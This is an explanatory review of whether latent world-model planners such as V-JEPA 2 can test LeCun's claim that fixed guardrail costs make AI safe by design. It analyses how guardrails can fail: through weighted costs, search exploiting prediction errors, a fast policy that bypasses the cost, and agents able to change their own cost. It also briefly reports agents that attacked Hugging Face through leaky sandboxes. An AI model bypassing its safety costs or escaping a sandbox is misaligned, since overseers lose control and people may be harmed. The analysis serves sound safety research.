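# How far current world-model planning systems are from testing guardrail-safety claims

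## What is the guardrail claim, and what would count as testing it?

A world-model planner is an AI system that chooses actions by predicting their outcomes. It uses a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. It gives each predicted outcome a cost, a number that is higher for worse outcomes. The planner searches for actions whose predicted outcome has a low cost and carries them out.

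Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was chief AI scientist at Meta until November 2025, claims that world-model planning systems can be made safe by design. The agent would be able to act only by planning against explicit costs, and its designers would fix some of those costs as safety rules, which he calls guardrails. This position combines several claims, some with much stronger evidence than others.

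### Planning with a world model

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. A camera takes an image, and a neural network called an encoder turns it into a latent state, a vector or feature map that represents the scene. The world model takes this latent state and a candidate action, such as moving ten centimetres to the left, and predicts the next latent state. The planner then feeds that prediction back into the model with a second action, and so on for the number of steps it plans ahead, called the planning horizon.

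In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun gives two practical reasons for predicting latent states instead of pictures. A video frame is full of details that no model could predict, and nobody knows how to write down a useful probability distribution over all possible frames. His remedy, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains the encoder and the predictor together so that the latent state keeps as much predictable information as possible and drops the rest.

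The planner also needs a task cost, a number that measures how far a predicted outcome is from the goal. In many current planners, the goal is given as a goal image, a picture of the desired outcome. The encoder turns this image into a latent state, and the task cost is the distance between that state and the predicted one. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a video-trained model that plans robot arm movements, works this way.

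The planner must then find good actions. If the model and the cost are smooth enough, it can compute how the cost would change with each action and adjust the actions step by step. A common alternative, the cross-entropy method (CEM), samples many action sequences, keeps those with the lowest cost, samples new ones around them, and repeats this for several iterations. Both methods return the lowest-cost plan they find, which is not guaranteed to be the best possible plan.

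A planner usually executes only the first action or first few actions of its plan, then takes a new image and plans again, which lets it correct for wrong predictions. Engineers call this model predictive control (MPC). LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes his planning procedure as an instance of this classical method, whose forward models date to the 1950s. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, say the key difference is that the world model is learned.

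### LeCun's objective-driven design

The 2022 paper is a position paper that reports no experiments and proposes an agent made of six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts future states, an actor proposes action sequences, and a cost module scores the predictions. A short-term memory stores states with their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules for the current task.

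The cost module carries the safety argument. It has a fixed part, the intrinsic cost, and a trainable part, the critic, which learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. Each part is a weighted sum of smaller terms, so that the total cost of a state s is

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s) + v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

where the IC terms are intrinsic and the TC terms belong to the critic. For a robot, LeCun's examples of intrinsic terms include force overloads, dangerous heat and low battery charge. He also lists drives such as curiosity and a kind of empathy. To prevent a drift towards bad behaviour, he writes, the intrinsic cost must be "immutable and not subject to learning", and closed to outside modification as well. The weights u and v are another matter. The configurator sets them, and it may set them differently from one task to the next. An unchangeable term with a changeable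 weight is a weaker safeguard than the word "immutable" suggests, since a weight of zero switches the term off.

In his later talks, LeCun emphasized safety and called the design objective-driven AI. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a lecture at Harvard, splits the cost into a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, and a guardrail objective, defined as "Immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The guardrail objective, called the guardrail cost below, is high when a predicted outcome breaks a safety rule. It applies to every state along the predicted path, so a plan that ends well but passes through a forbidden state is still penalized. When an agent plans at several levels, from "get to Paris" down to single steps on the pavement, the slides put guardrails at each level. LeCun calls for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning", and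 concludes that guardrail objectives can make them "safe by construction".

The best argument for the design is its contrast with fine-tuning. Developers shape a large language model's behaviour partly by training it further on examples of good answers. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun objects that such training covers the common questions but leaves a long tail of others on which the model may fail. A planner computes its cost anew in each situation, so a rule against hitting people would apply even in a kitchen that its trainers never saw, provided that the encoder and the world model still work there. The design therefore moves the problem of unfamiliar situations from the agent's behaviour to its predictions, and experiments are needed to show whether that is an improvement.

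In 2025 LeCun restated the idea in a LinkedIn post replying to Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to give AI something like maternal instincts. As Crest Africa quotes the post, he wants to hardwire the architecture of AI systems so that "the only actions they can take" are steps towards the goals people set for them, "subject to guardrails". The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists the guardrails he had in mind. Two are broad, subservience to humans and empathy. Many others are simple and low-level, such as "Don't run people over" and a rule against swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

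LeCun now pursues the programme as executive chairman of AMI Labs, the company he founded after leaving Meta. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, the company has raised $1.03 billion, and he has given no definite date for a first world model. On its website, AMI Labs promises open publications, open source and "controllable and safe" systems that plan action sequences "subject to safety guardrails". The site lists no released model and no test of a guardrail. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, the company's vice-president for world models, told a conference that AMI was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Evidence on the guardrail claim therefore has to come from other planners, most of which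 were built to show capability.

### Weighted costs and hard constraints

LeCun's statements don't settle whether a guardrail is a cost added to the agent's other costs or a condition that its plans must meet. The Harvard slides describe an agent that "minimizes the objectives", which suggests adding the costs together. But the same slides also say that such systems "must satisfy" their objectives, and the phrase "subject to guardrails" uses the words with which mathematicians introduce a condition that a solution has to meet.

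Write T for the task cost, G for the guardrail cost, and s₁ to sₙ for the states that the world model predicts over a horizon of n steps. In the first design the planner minimises a weighted sum:

J = T(sₙ) + w × [G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ)]

The weight w sets the price of a violation in units of task cost. In the second design the guardrail is a hard constraint, a rule that excludes a plan outright, whatever its task cost:

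minimise T(sₙ), subject to G(sₜ) = 0 for every step t from 1 to n

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a knife to a chopping board, and a person's hand is in the way. Plan A moves the knife straight across. It reaches the board, so its task cost is 0, but it hits the hand, so its total guardrail cost is 1. Plan B stops short of the hand, so its task cost is 5 and its guardrail cost is 0.

| Design | Score of plan A | Score of plan B | Plan executed |
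|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 3 | 0 + 3 × 1 = 3 | 5 + 3 × 0 = 5 | A |
| Weighted sum, w = 10 | 0 + 10 × 1 = 10 | 5 + 10 × 0 = 5 | B |
| Hard constraint | excluded | 5 | B |
| Hard constraint, but the model predicts that A is harmless | 0 | 5 | A |

The planner switches from A to B at a weight of 5, which is the gap in task cost between the two plans. A weight that is safe for one task may therefore be unsafe for another. If stopping short added 50 to the task cost instead of 5, a planner with a weight of 10 would again send the knife through the hand. Designers who rely on a weighted sum need an upper limit on how much any violation could reduce the task cost, and nobody has such a limit for an open-ended assistant. A hard constraint avoids this problem, but sometimes no available plan satisfies it, for instance when a moving vehicle can neither stop nor swerve in time. Designers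 have to decide beforehand what the agent should do in such cases.

No choice of weight helps in the last row of the table. If the model predicts a guardrail cost of 0 for plan A, a planner with a weight of a million picks A as readily as one with a weight of 3. Weights and constraints determine what the planner does when the task conflicts with the rule, but they don't improve the model's predictions.

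The choice of design matters again when the model has only partial knowledge. LeCun's slides allow for a model that predicts several possible futures, and mention planning for either the average case or the worst. Suppose the model gives a 10 per cent chance that the sweep strikes the hand. Plan A then has an average guardrail cost of 0.1 and, at a weight of 10, a score of 1, so a planner that uses the average executes it. A worst-case planner uses the full cost of 1 and executes plan B. It would also refuse many harmless plans, because few actions near people have a worst case without injury. The same slides list "Planning with inaccurate world models" as an unsolved problem.

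### What a test would need

A planner can reach its goals without showing that its guardrail works. A test has to include tasks in which the plan that scores best on the task objective breaks the safety rule, because otherwise the guardrail has nothing to prevent. Experimenters must count the violations that occur when the agent executes its plans in the real or simulated environment, not those the model predicts. The violation rate is the share of executed trials in which the agent broke the safety rule. Experimenters also need to test the same planner without its guardrail for comparison. Because a robot arm that never moves would commit no violations, they must record how often each version completes the task.

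Even a good test of this kind would cover only part of LeCun's claim, which holds only if all six of the following statements are true.

1. *The agent pursues only the cost it is given.* In a plain MPC planner this is close to true by construction, because the search compares plans by their cost and by nothing else. The 2022 architecture is less plain. Its critic is trainable, so part of the number that the agent minimises comes from learning, and an error in the critic can pull behaviour away from what the designers wrote. Experimenters could log every plan that the search considered and check that the executed one had the lowest cost. They would then have to ask how much of that cost came from learned terms.

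2. *The guardrail cost recognises real violations.* The guardrail cost never touches the world directly. It reads a latent state, and a JEPA encoder learns to keep what is predictable, with no instruction to keep what is dangerous. If the encoder drops a thin glass edge or a child's hand, no cost computed from the latent state can respond to it. Retraining raises a further difficulty. A fixed formula applied to a latent state changes its meaning when the encoder changes, so an immutable guardrail needs either a frozen encoder or a new check after each round of training. The direct test is to show the system recorded violations and near misses and see whether the cost tells them apart.

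3. *The world model foresees violations.* Recognising a collision in an image is easier than predicting one three seconds ahead. Some theory exists on when a latent model can be trusted. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports a theorem by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero: under certain conditions a type of JEPA recovers the true variables of its environment up to a rotation, and planning in its latent space yields the same actions as planning with the true variables. The conditions are strict. The hidden variables must follow a Gaussian distribution, and the training data must explore the possible states roughly evenly. On a simulated two-joint arm, evenly sampled data let the model recover the joint angles almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.95. With data from a goal-directed policy the figure never passed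 0.5. A robot at work produces data of the goal-directed kind, and for safety the gaps matter most, because a competent robot seldom records the accidents that its guardrail is there to prevent.

4. *This holds under more search and longer horizons.* Search favours plans that look cheap, including those that look cheap by mistake. Suppose that the model wrongly scores one harmful plan in a thousand as harmless, and that these errors are independent. A search over 100 harmful plans then has about a 10 per cent chance of meeting at least one such error, and a search over 10,000 is almost certain to. The planner will not always choose the misjudged plan, but a harmful shortcut often has a low task cost. Longer horizons add a second source of error. In the Harvard lecture LeCun argues that language models are doomed because a small chance of error e at every token leaves only a (1−e)ⁿ chance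 that an answer of n tokens is correct. A world model that runs on its own predictions faces similar arithmetic: at 1 per cent per step, the chance of an error-free prediction is about 90 per cent after 10 steps and 37 per cent after 100. MPC softens this by taking a new observation after each action, which is of little use when the first action is the irreversible one. A test would hold the task and the guardrail fixed, increase the number of sampled plans and then the horizon, and watch the violation rate.

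5. *The agent cannot change or bypass the cost.* For an arm bolted to a table, with its software on a machine it cannot reach, this is nearly trivial. It becomes a serious condition for an agent that can write code or alter the computer on which it runs. LeCun's own architecture also contains a bypass. Planning is slow, so the 2022 paper adds a fast mode in which a trained policy maps the perceived state straight to an action, without consulting the world model or the cost. The policy learns by imitating the planner, and so may well pick up the planner's respect for the guardrails. But it then respects them through training, which is the kind of safety that "by design, not by fine-tuning" was meant to replace.

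6. *A finite set of guardrails covers the harms that matter.* A rule about knives is easy to state, and "empathy" is not. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* places the open problem in the intrinsic cost module itself. LeCun's answer, in the Harvard slides, is that people already have long practice in designing objectives for powerful entities, in the form of law, and that they will get the guardrails right "through trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems". Legislators, however, amend laws after they fail, whereas the 2022 paper closes the intrinsic cost to outside modification. On a literal reading the errors would all have to come to light before deployment. LeCun's comments on the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 show how demanding that is. "Those agents are doing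 exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, and he blamed leaky sandboxes. Those agents were not planners of the kind he proposes. If his diagnosis is right, though, obedience to the objective did not prevent the harm, and a guardrail would have prevented it only if somebody had thought to write that guardrail beforehand.

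## What does V-JEPA 2 show about planning with an explicit cost?

V-JEPA 2 is a world model that Meta released in June 2025 and LeCun co-authored. Its robot version, V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"), comes close to the design in LeCun's talks, because it chooses every movement of a robot arm by minimising a cost that its designers wrote down. In trials it picked up and moved objects in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. The trials show that planning against an explicit cost can work on a real robot, but they did not test whether a guardrail cost would work, because the cost measured only the distance to the goal.

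### From video to a plan

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained the system in two stages. The first stage trained the encoder, a network of about 1 billion parameters, on more than 1 million hours of internet video. Training hid patches of each clip, and the network learned to predict the latent states of the hidden patches from the visible ones. The videos included no record of robot commands, so the encoder learned how scenes look and change, but not what motor commands do.

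The team then froze the encoder, so that no later training could change it. A fixed guardrail cost would need such a freeze.

The second stage added a predictor of about 300 million parameters that takes actions as input. The team trained it on four-second clips from Droid, a dataset of recordings of people steering a Franka Panda arm by remote control. The clips totaled less than 62 hours and included both failed and successful attempts. Training used no rewards and no labels for the task or its outcome.

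Each clip has 16 frames. For each frame, the encoder outputs a 16 by 16 grid of patches with 1,408 numbers per patch, and this grid is the latent state. Seven more numbers describe the gripper's position (three), orientation (three) and opening (one). An action is the change in these seven numbers between consecutive frames, which are a quarter of a second apart.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. Both use the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. Write zₖ for the true latent state of frame k and ẑₖ for the predicted one. For the first loss, the predictor receives the true states up to frame k and predicts frame k+1, and the loss averages its error over the 15 transitions in a clip:

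one-step loss = (1/15) × [‖ẑ₂ − z₂‖₁ + … + ‖ẑ₁₆ − z₁₆‖₁]

For the second loss, the predictor receives only the first frame and two actions. It predicts frame 2, takes that prediction as its new input, and predicts frame 3:

two-step loss = ‖ẑ₃ − z₃‖₁

The two-step loss trains the predictor to handle errors in its own earlier predictions, which it must do whenever a plan has more than one step. But training covers only two such steps, so a longer plan requires more consecutive predictions than the predictor was trained on.

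With g for the latent state of the goal image, z for the current latent state, s for the current state of the gripper and P for the predictor, a sequence of T actions has the cost

cost(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − g‖₁

The planner minimises this cost using CEM, with 10 rounds of 800 samples, and keeps the best 10 samples from each round. The arm executes one action before the system plans again. The planning horizon in the reported trials was one action, so a guardrail cost summed over the whole predicted path, as LeCun's slides propose, would have had only one term.

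V-JEPA 2's planner returns the mean of its final sampling distribution, which need not be one of the candidates it scored. This is harmless with a distance cost, because the samples have usually drawn close together by the last round. But if a guardrail allowed the robot arm to pass a person's hand on either side, the mean of a plan that passes on the left and one that passes on the right would go through the hand. A planner with a hard constraint would therefore have to check the action it is about to execute as well as the samples.

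### Results on real robots

Assran's team ran the same model on Franka arms in two laboratories, with one low-resolution camera on each arm. The team did 10 trials per task in each laboratory and varied the object's position and the arm's starting pose.

For comparison, the team tested two other systems. Octo is an open robot model that maps the current image and the goal image directly to actions, without search. Its developers had trained it on more than 1 million robot recordings, and the team trained it further to imitate the recorded actions in Droid. Cosmos is Nvidia's video-generation model. The team also trained it on Droid, then planned with it using CEM, with the distance to the goal in Cosmos's latent space as the cost. The team tested Cosmos only in the second laboratory.

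| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | Cosmos, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Move a held cup | 75% | 15% | 60% | not reported |
| Move a held box | 75% | 70% | 70% | not reported |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

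The samples are small. V-JEPA 2-AC picked and placed a cup in 16 of 20 trials, or 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 56 to 94 per cent. Octo succeeded in 3 of 20, with an interval of about 3 to 38 per cent, so V-JEPA 2-AC was clearly better at this task. The success rates of 75 and 70 per cent for moving a held box differ by only one trial. Twenty trials can distinguish a good planner from a poor one, but showing that violations are rare would take many more.

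Octo is the more interesting comparison for LeCun's argument because it acts from training alone, while V-JEPA 2-AC computes a cost in each situation. V-JEPA 2-AC did better on most tasks, in rooms new to both systems. But the systems differ in their encoders and training data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of planning from that of better vision.

Cosmos also planned against an explicit distance cost, and it failed at almost every task except reaching. Speed may be part of the reason. On the same graphics card, Cosmos needed 4 minutes to choose one action from 80 samples per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds with 800. Each predicted outcome took Cosmos about 0.3 seconds and V-JEPA 2-AC about 2 milliseconds. Cosmos therefore tried a tenth as many samples per round and also used a different model, and the trials don't show which difference held it back. At 4 minutes per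 action, one pick-and-place attempt takes more than an hour, which is a practical reason for LeCun's preference for latent states over pictures.

Even the successful movements were imprecise. In the three reaching tasks that the team measured, the gripper ended less than 4 cm from its target. When the team mapped the cost of different movements in one of these tasks, the cost was lowest for a movement of about 5 cm, although the correct movement was 10 cm in the same direction. Replanning corrects such errors on the way to a goal, but a single error could break a rule that a blade must stay at least 3 cm from a hand.

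### What people supplied

Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) reports success rates of 65 to 80 per cent for picking and placing new objects in new environments. According to the same announcement, the robot followed a series of visual sub-goals for this task. People chose the three images: the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. They also fixed the schedule, so the planner worked towards the first image for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4, and switched whether or not the arm had reached the sub-goal.

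A planner that looks one action ahead needs sub-goal images for pick-and-place tasks. Suppose it receives only the final image, which shows the cup on the far side of the table and the gripper beside it. Moving the empty gripper to the far side immediately makes the scene look more like the goal, while fetching the cup may at first make it look less like the goal. The planner therefore moves the gripper across without the cup. Assran and colleagues accordingly list pick-and-place without sub-goal images among the tasks that need longer planning.

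*RoboJEPA* (2026) tested latent world models on the same type of arm as V-JEPA 2-AC, but with a single goal image and no sub-goals. Its 1-billion-parameter model succeeded in 50 per cent of grasping trials but only 10 per cent of pick-and-place trials. V-JEPA 2-AC, which used sub-goals, succeeded in 65 to 80 per cent of pick-and-place trials. The gap is only a rough sign of what the sub-goals contributed, because the models and tasks also differed.

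The sub-goals make it unclear whether safe behaviour would come from a guardrail. If a person picks intermediate images that lead the arm around an obstacle, the arm may avoid the obstacle without any guardrail. Guardrails also tend to require detours that a one-step planner can't find. To go around a hand, the arm must first move in a direction that brings it no closer to the goal, so a one-step planner would probably stop in front of the hand. Stopping is safe in this example, but the task fails.

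The camera position was the third thing people chose. The model isn't given the camera's position, so it must infer from the image which way "left" and "forward" are for the arm. The robot's base is often out of view, and then the inference fails. The team tried several positions by hand and kept one that worked well in all its experiments.

The team measured this problem in an appendix. They placed the camera at angles between roughly 35 and 85 degrees around the table, had the arm make 200 random movements at each, and compared every real movement with the one the model inferred from the images. The inferred directions were rotated by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the camera's angle. The average error was about 1.6 cm for movements of about 5 cm. Because the error is so regular, a short calibration could correct it, but the team did none in its trials. A guardrail that uses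 the same predictions would have the same rotation error. If someone bumped the camera, the planner could predict that the arm will pass to one side of a person when it is heading for them.

### One cost and one cap

V-JEPA 2-AC supports the first of the six statements in the guardrail claim, that the agent pursues only the cost it is given. It has no learned critic and no fast mode that acts without planning. Assran's team suggests that a trained policy could save time by proposing starting points for the search. This would weaken the cost's control less than the fast mode in LeCun's 2022 architecture, which bypasses planning, because the cost would still rank the candidates.

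V-JEPA 2 provides little support for the other five statements because its cost was only the L1 distance to the goal image, with no terms for collisions, force or people.

The planner had one hard constraint, which kept any single action from moving the gripper more than about 13 cm. The paper describes this limit as an L1 ball of radius 0.075, but such a ball would cap the movement at 7.5 cm. The 13 cm figure fits a limit of 7.5 cm along each of three axes (7.5 × √3 ≈ 13). The stated reason for the cap was that the model predicts large movements less accurately, because they are rare in the training data. The cap also has some safety value, since the camera takes a new image at least every 13 cm, but it is the same whether the gripper is moving through empty air or into someone's hand.

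The appendix on the robot experiments covers training settings, start and goal images, decoded predictions and the camera analysis. The team reports no collision count, contact force or other measure of safety there or in the main text. A trial counted as a success if the arm completed the task. Such a measure can hide mistakes made along the way. *RoboJEPA*, for example, explicitly counts a pick-and-place trial as a success if the object ends up at the target, however often the arm dropped it. Anyone who wants a violation rate from the V-JEPA 2 experiments would have to go back to the recordings, if they exist, and decide what counts as a violation.

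The goal image is arguably a weak guardrail itself. It shows the whole scene, so a plan that ends with a broken glass in view should differ more from the goal image, and so have a higher cost, than a plan that leaves the glass standing. But the size of this penalty depends on how much the damage changes the latent state, and a small injury may change it less than a shifted tablecloth. Damage outside the image does not raise the cost, and neither does anything that happens along the way if the final scene looks right. No V-JEPA 2 trial measured whether the goal image has any protective effect.

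### Can the model predict what a guardrail would need?

A guardrail cost needs predictions of harmful events, and V-JEPA 2-AC has shown some physical understanding. To inspect its predictions, the team trained a separate network to turn latent states back into pictures. They then gave the model the same arm movements with the gripper closed and with it open. The predicted cup moved with the arm when the gripper was closed and stayed where it was when the gripper was open. The rest of the scene, such as a shelf, stayed still in both cases. The team observed that errors accumulated, and by the last frame the predicted cup was slightly lower than the real one. The arm moves freely in these examples, so they don't test whether the model would predict what happens when the arm hits the shelf.

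People are harder to predict than shelves because the planning formula starts from one frame, and a still image doesn't show whether or where a hand is moving. The search also takes 16 seconds, so the frame is out of date by the time the arm moves. If a hand enters the workspace during the search, the prediction doesn't include it, and no guardrail cost could reflect it.

The best evidence on human movement comes from a test of V-JEPA 2 that didn't involve a robot. The team trained a small classifier on the model's latent states to predict what a person in a kitchen video would do one second later. Averaged across action types, the correct action was among the classifier's top five guesses 39.7 per cent of the time. That was a record on this benchmark, which has thousands of possible actions. Accuracy fell sharply as the team increased the interval from one second towards ten. A guardrail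 doesn't have to predict which object a person will pick up. Predicting where their arm will be may well be easier, but the team didn't test that.

Some dangerous properties don't appear in an image. In *IMPULSE*, Jin and Chou (2026) simulated T-shaped blocks that look identical but differ in friction, bounce and resistance to turning, so the same push sends them to different places. They trained their own small predictor on V-JEPA 2's frozen latent states. Giving the predictor a summary of three test pushes on the same block reduced its error in forecasting the scene one second ahead by about 12 per cent. A robot could similarly nudge an unfamiliar object before lifting it, though this would be riskier with a full glass than with a wooden block.

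Assran and colleagues write that longer plans are harder still because prediction errors grow and the number of possible action sequences increases exponentially with the horizon. Meta adds that V-JEPA 2 learns and predicts at a single time scale, and lists models that plan at several levels as a next step. LeCun's slides put guardrails at each of those levels, but V-JEPA 2-AC has only the lowest level.

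### What V-JEPA 2.1 and other tests changed

V-JEPA 2's successor, *V-JEPA 2.1* (March 2026), fixed one of these weaknesses. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2's latent states were noisy and held little usable information about where things are. They traced the problem to the training loss, which V-JEPA 2 applied only to the hidden patches, so nothing forced the encoder to keep local detail in the visible ones. V-JEPA 2.1 applies the loss to all patches and at several layers of the encoder.

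A single linear layer trained to read distances from the latent states of indoor photographs had an error of 0.642 with V-JEPA 2 and 0.350 with a V-JEPA 2.1 encoder of the same size. With the same method for marking out objects, the score for overlap with the true outlines rose from 24.4 to 47.8. These results bear on the second statement of the guardrail claim, that the guardrail cost recognises real violations. A cost that must tell how far a blade is from a hand would get better information about distance from V-JEPA 2.1 than from V-JEPA 2, where that information is poor. The results don't show that the new states keep the particular details that a guardrail needs.

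The improvement on the robot was smaller. The team trained the same kind of predictor on Droid and repeated the cup tasks, with 10 trials each. Grasping succeeded in 60 per cent of trials with V-JEPA 2, 70 per cent with the new predictor at a horizon of 1, and 80 per cent at a horizon of 8 with fewer samples. Pick-and-place stayed at 80 per cent throughout. A rise from 6 to 8 successes in 10 could easily be chance, since the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 26 to 88 per cent and 44 to 97 per cent.

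The longer horizon may be the more important result. Assran's team had reported that longer horizons "also worked reasonably well" for V-JEPA 2 but took more computing time. Mur-Labadia and colleagues found that the older model's success rate fell when it planned further ahead, while the newer model's grasping improved. If larger trials confirm this, a guardrail cost could apply to eight predicted states instead of one, and the planner would have a chance to find a way around an obstacle. Planning further ahead still slows reactions, though. The search took 3 seconds per action with a horizon of 1 and 14 seconds with a horizon of 8, even on a faster processor than the one in the original comparison.

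In the remaining failures, the gripper either closed too early and missed the cup or opened slightly on the way and dropped it. Mur-Labadia's team rightly counts these as failed tasks. A dropped cup is also a small accident, and if the cup held hot coffee, it would be the kind a guardrail is supposed to prevent. The sub-goal images show the cup in the gripper, so the task cost already penalised any drop the model predicted, but the arm still dropped the cup.

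Outside Meta, *Slot-JEPA* (2026) tested a V-JEPA 2.1 planner on simulated arm tasks and obtained a success rate of 35.2 per cent. The experimenters helped the planner by supplying the true target position until the gripper was within 30 cm, because the L1 distance gives weak guidance when the arm is far from its target. The paper proposes a competing planner, one of several newer designs that outperform V-JEPA 2.1 on their own benchmarks, and its tasks differ from Meta's. The most useful comparison is therefore between two versions of the V-JEPA 2.1 planner. When the experimenters replaced only the predictor and kept the latent states and the cost, success rose to 58.3 per cent. The second version succeeded much more often with the same explicit cost because it predicted the consequences of its actions better.

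## What have other latent planners added since 2024?

Like V-JEPA 2-AC, most other latent planners of the past two years use the distance to a goal image as their task cost. They differ in encoder, predictor, search and planning horizon. The newest ones choose their own sub-goals, and some plan many times faster. None of these planners adds a guardrail cost, but the results are still relevant to two conditions of the guardrail claim: whether the latent state contains the information needed to apply a rule, and how far ahead the model predicts correctly.

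### Prediction over frozen image features

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built a planner on an existing encoder, DINOv2. This general-purpose image model divides a picture into patches and outputs one vector per patch. The team froze DINOv2 and trained only a predictor, using recorded trajectories without rewards. The predictor takes recent latent states and actions and predicts the patch vectors of the next frame.

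The planner uses CEM to minimise the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the goal's:

cost = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²

As with V-JEPA 2-AC, nothing that happens before the last state enters the cost.

The team tested DINO-WM in six simulations, with 50 start-goal pairs in four of them. It succeeded in 98 per cent of maze trials, 96 per cent of trials where the agent had to find a door in a wall, and 92 per cent of arm-reaching trials. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, it succeeded in 90 per cent. In the other two, where it moved a rope and a pile of particles, it ended closer to the target shape than the three rival world models.

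Replacing the separate vectors for each patch with one summary vector for the whole image cut success from 90 to 44 per cent on Push-T and from 96 to 58 per cent in the wall task, but hardly changed the maze result. A guardrail that depends on distances would need the spatial detail that the summary vector lost.

DINO-WM did worse in new situations. It still succeeded in 82 per cent of trials when walls and doors were in unfamiliar positions, but in only 34 per cent when block shapes were unfamiliar. Zhou's team attributes the lower score to the difficulty of inferring physical properties after training on only four shapes. A guardrail against knocking things over would depend on the same properties.

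### Learning the encoder from pixels

A frozen encoder keeps whatever features its original training favoured. PLDM, which Vlad Sobal and colleagues published in 2025, trains the encoder and predictor together. If this joint training rewards only accurate prediction, the encoder can collapse, giving every image the same latent state, which makes prediction trivial and the model useless. PLDM prevents collapse with several additional loss terms.

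*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested a very small PLDM, with about 53,000 parameters, in simulated mazes seen from above. The model learned from random movements in 25 mazes and then planned in 20 new ones. It reached the goal in every trial when the shortest path was 5 to 8 cells long, in 84 per cent of trials at 9 to 12 cells, and in 44 per cent at 13 to 16. HIQL, which learns a policy for reaching goals and does not plan with a world model, scored 88, 73 and 48 per cent. Planning did better on the short and medium paths, but not on the longest ones.

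LeWorldModel, or LeWM, simplifies the training. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use a prediction loss and a single term against collapse:

loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ × SIGReg(Z)

SIGReg measures how far a batch of latent states Z is from a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. It projects the states onto 1,024 random directions and tests whether the values along each one follow a bell curve. Identical states fail this test, so the encoder can't collapse. The weight λ is the only setting that needs tuning in practice.

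LeWM has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. It turns each image into a single vector and plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which processes about 200 times as many vectors per image. Its success rate on Push-T was 18 per cent higher than PLDM's. With equal computing budgets, it also beat DINO-WM on Push-T and on a task where a simulated arm moves a cube. So one vector can hold enough detail for some manipulation tasks if the encoder is trained on them.

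Faster planning would let a guardrail react sooner, and LeWM is convenient for experiments because it needs little compute. Other teams have since added constraints to LeWM. But LeWM learns a new encoder in every training run, so a latent guardrail would have to be checked again after each one. DINO-WM avoids this because its encoder is frozen.

### Which design choices raised success?

In *What drives success in physical planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DINO-WM and changed one component at a time. They call planners in this family JEPA-WMs.

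CEM with a squared distance was the best search method overall. Methods that follow the slope of the cost did well when the arm could move straight towards its goal, but got stuck in tasks that required a detour. A planner that has to go around a person faces the same difficulty.

Giving the model the robot's own position consistently improved results. Giving it two frames instead of one brought a large gain, because velocity can be inferred from two frames. V-JEPA 2-AC plans from one frame, so adding a second would partly remedy its inability to detect hand motion. Much longer histories didn't help, and three frames worked best in the simulations.

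Training the predictor on its own earlier predictions also helped, with two steps working best in simulation and six on the Droid robot recordings. DINO encoders beat V-JEPA encoders, probably because they mark out objects more finely. Larger models improved results on Droid but not in simulation.

The team then combined the best choices for each environment. Metaworld and RoboCasa are simulated robot benchmarks. The figures in the table are success rates, except in the last row.

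| Task | DINO-WM | V-JEPA 2-AC | Best JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 81.6% | not reported | 83.9% |
| Wall with door | 64.1% | not reported | 78.8% |
| Push-T | 66.0% | not reported | 70.2% |
| Metaworld, reach | 44.8% | not reported | 58.2% |
| Metaworld, reach past a wall | 35.1% | not reported | 41.6% |
| RoboCasa, reach | 19.1% | 16.2% | 25.4% |
| RoboCasa, place | 21.7% | 33.1% | 30.7% |
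| Droid, action score | 39.4 | 42.9 | 48.2 |

The new model beat DINO-WM by an average of 8 percentage points over the seven tasks with success rates. It beat V-JEPA 2-AC by 9 points on reaching but trailed it by 2 on placing. The RoboCasa reaching scores varied by 13 points or more for two of the three models, which is too much to settle the ranking. The Droid score compares the planner's actions with those of a human operator in recorded videos, so no robot carried out the planned actions.

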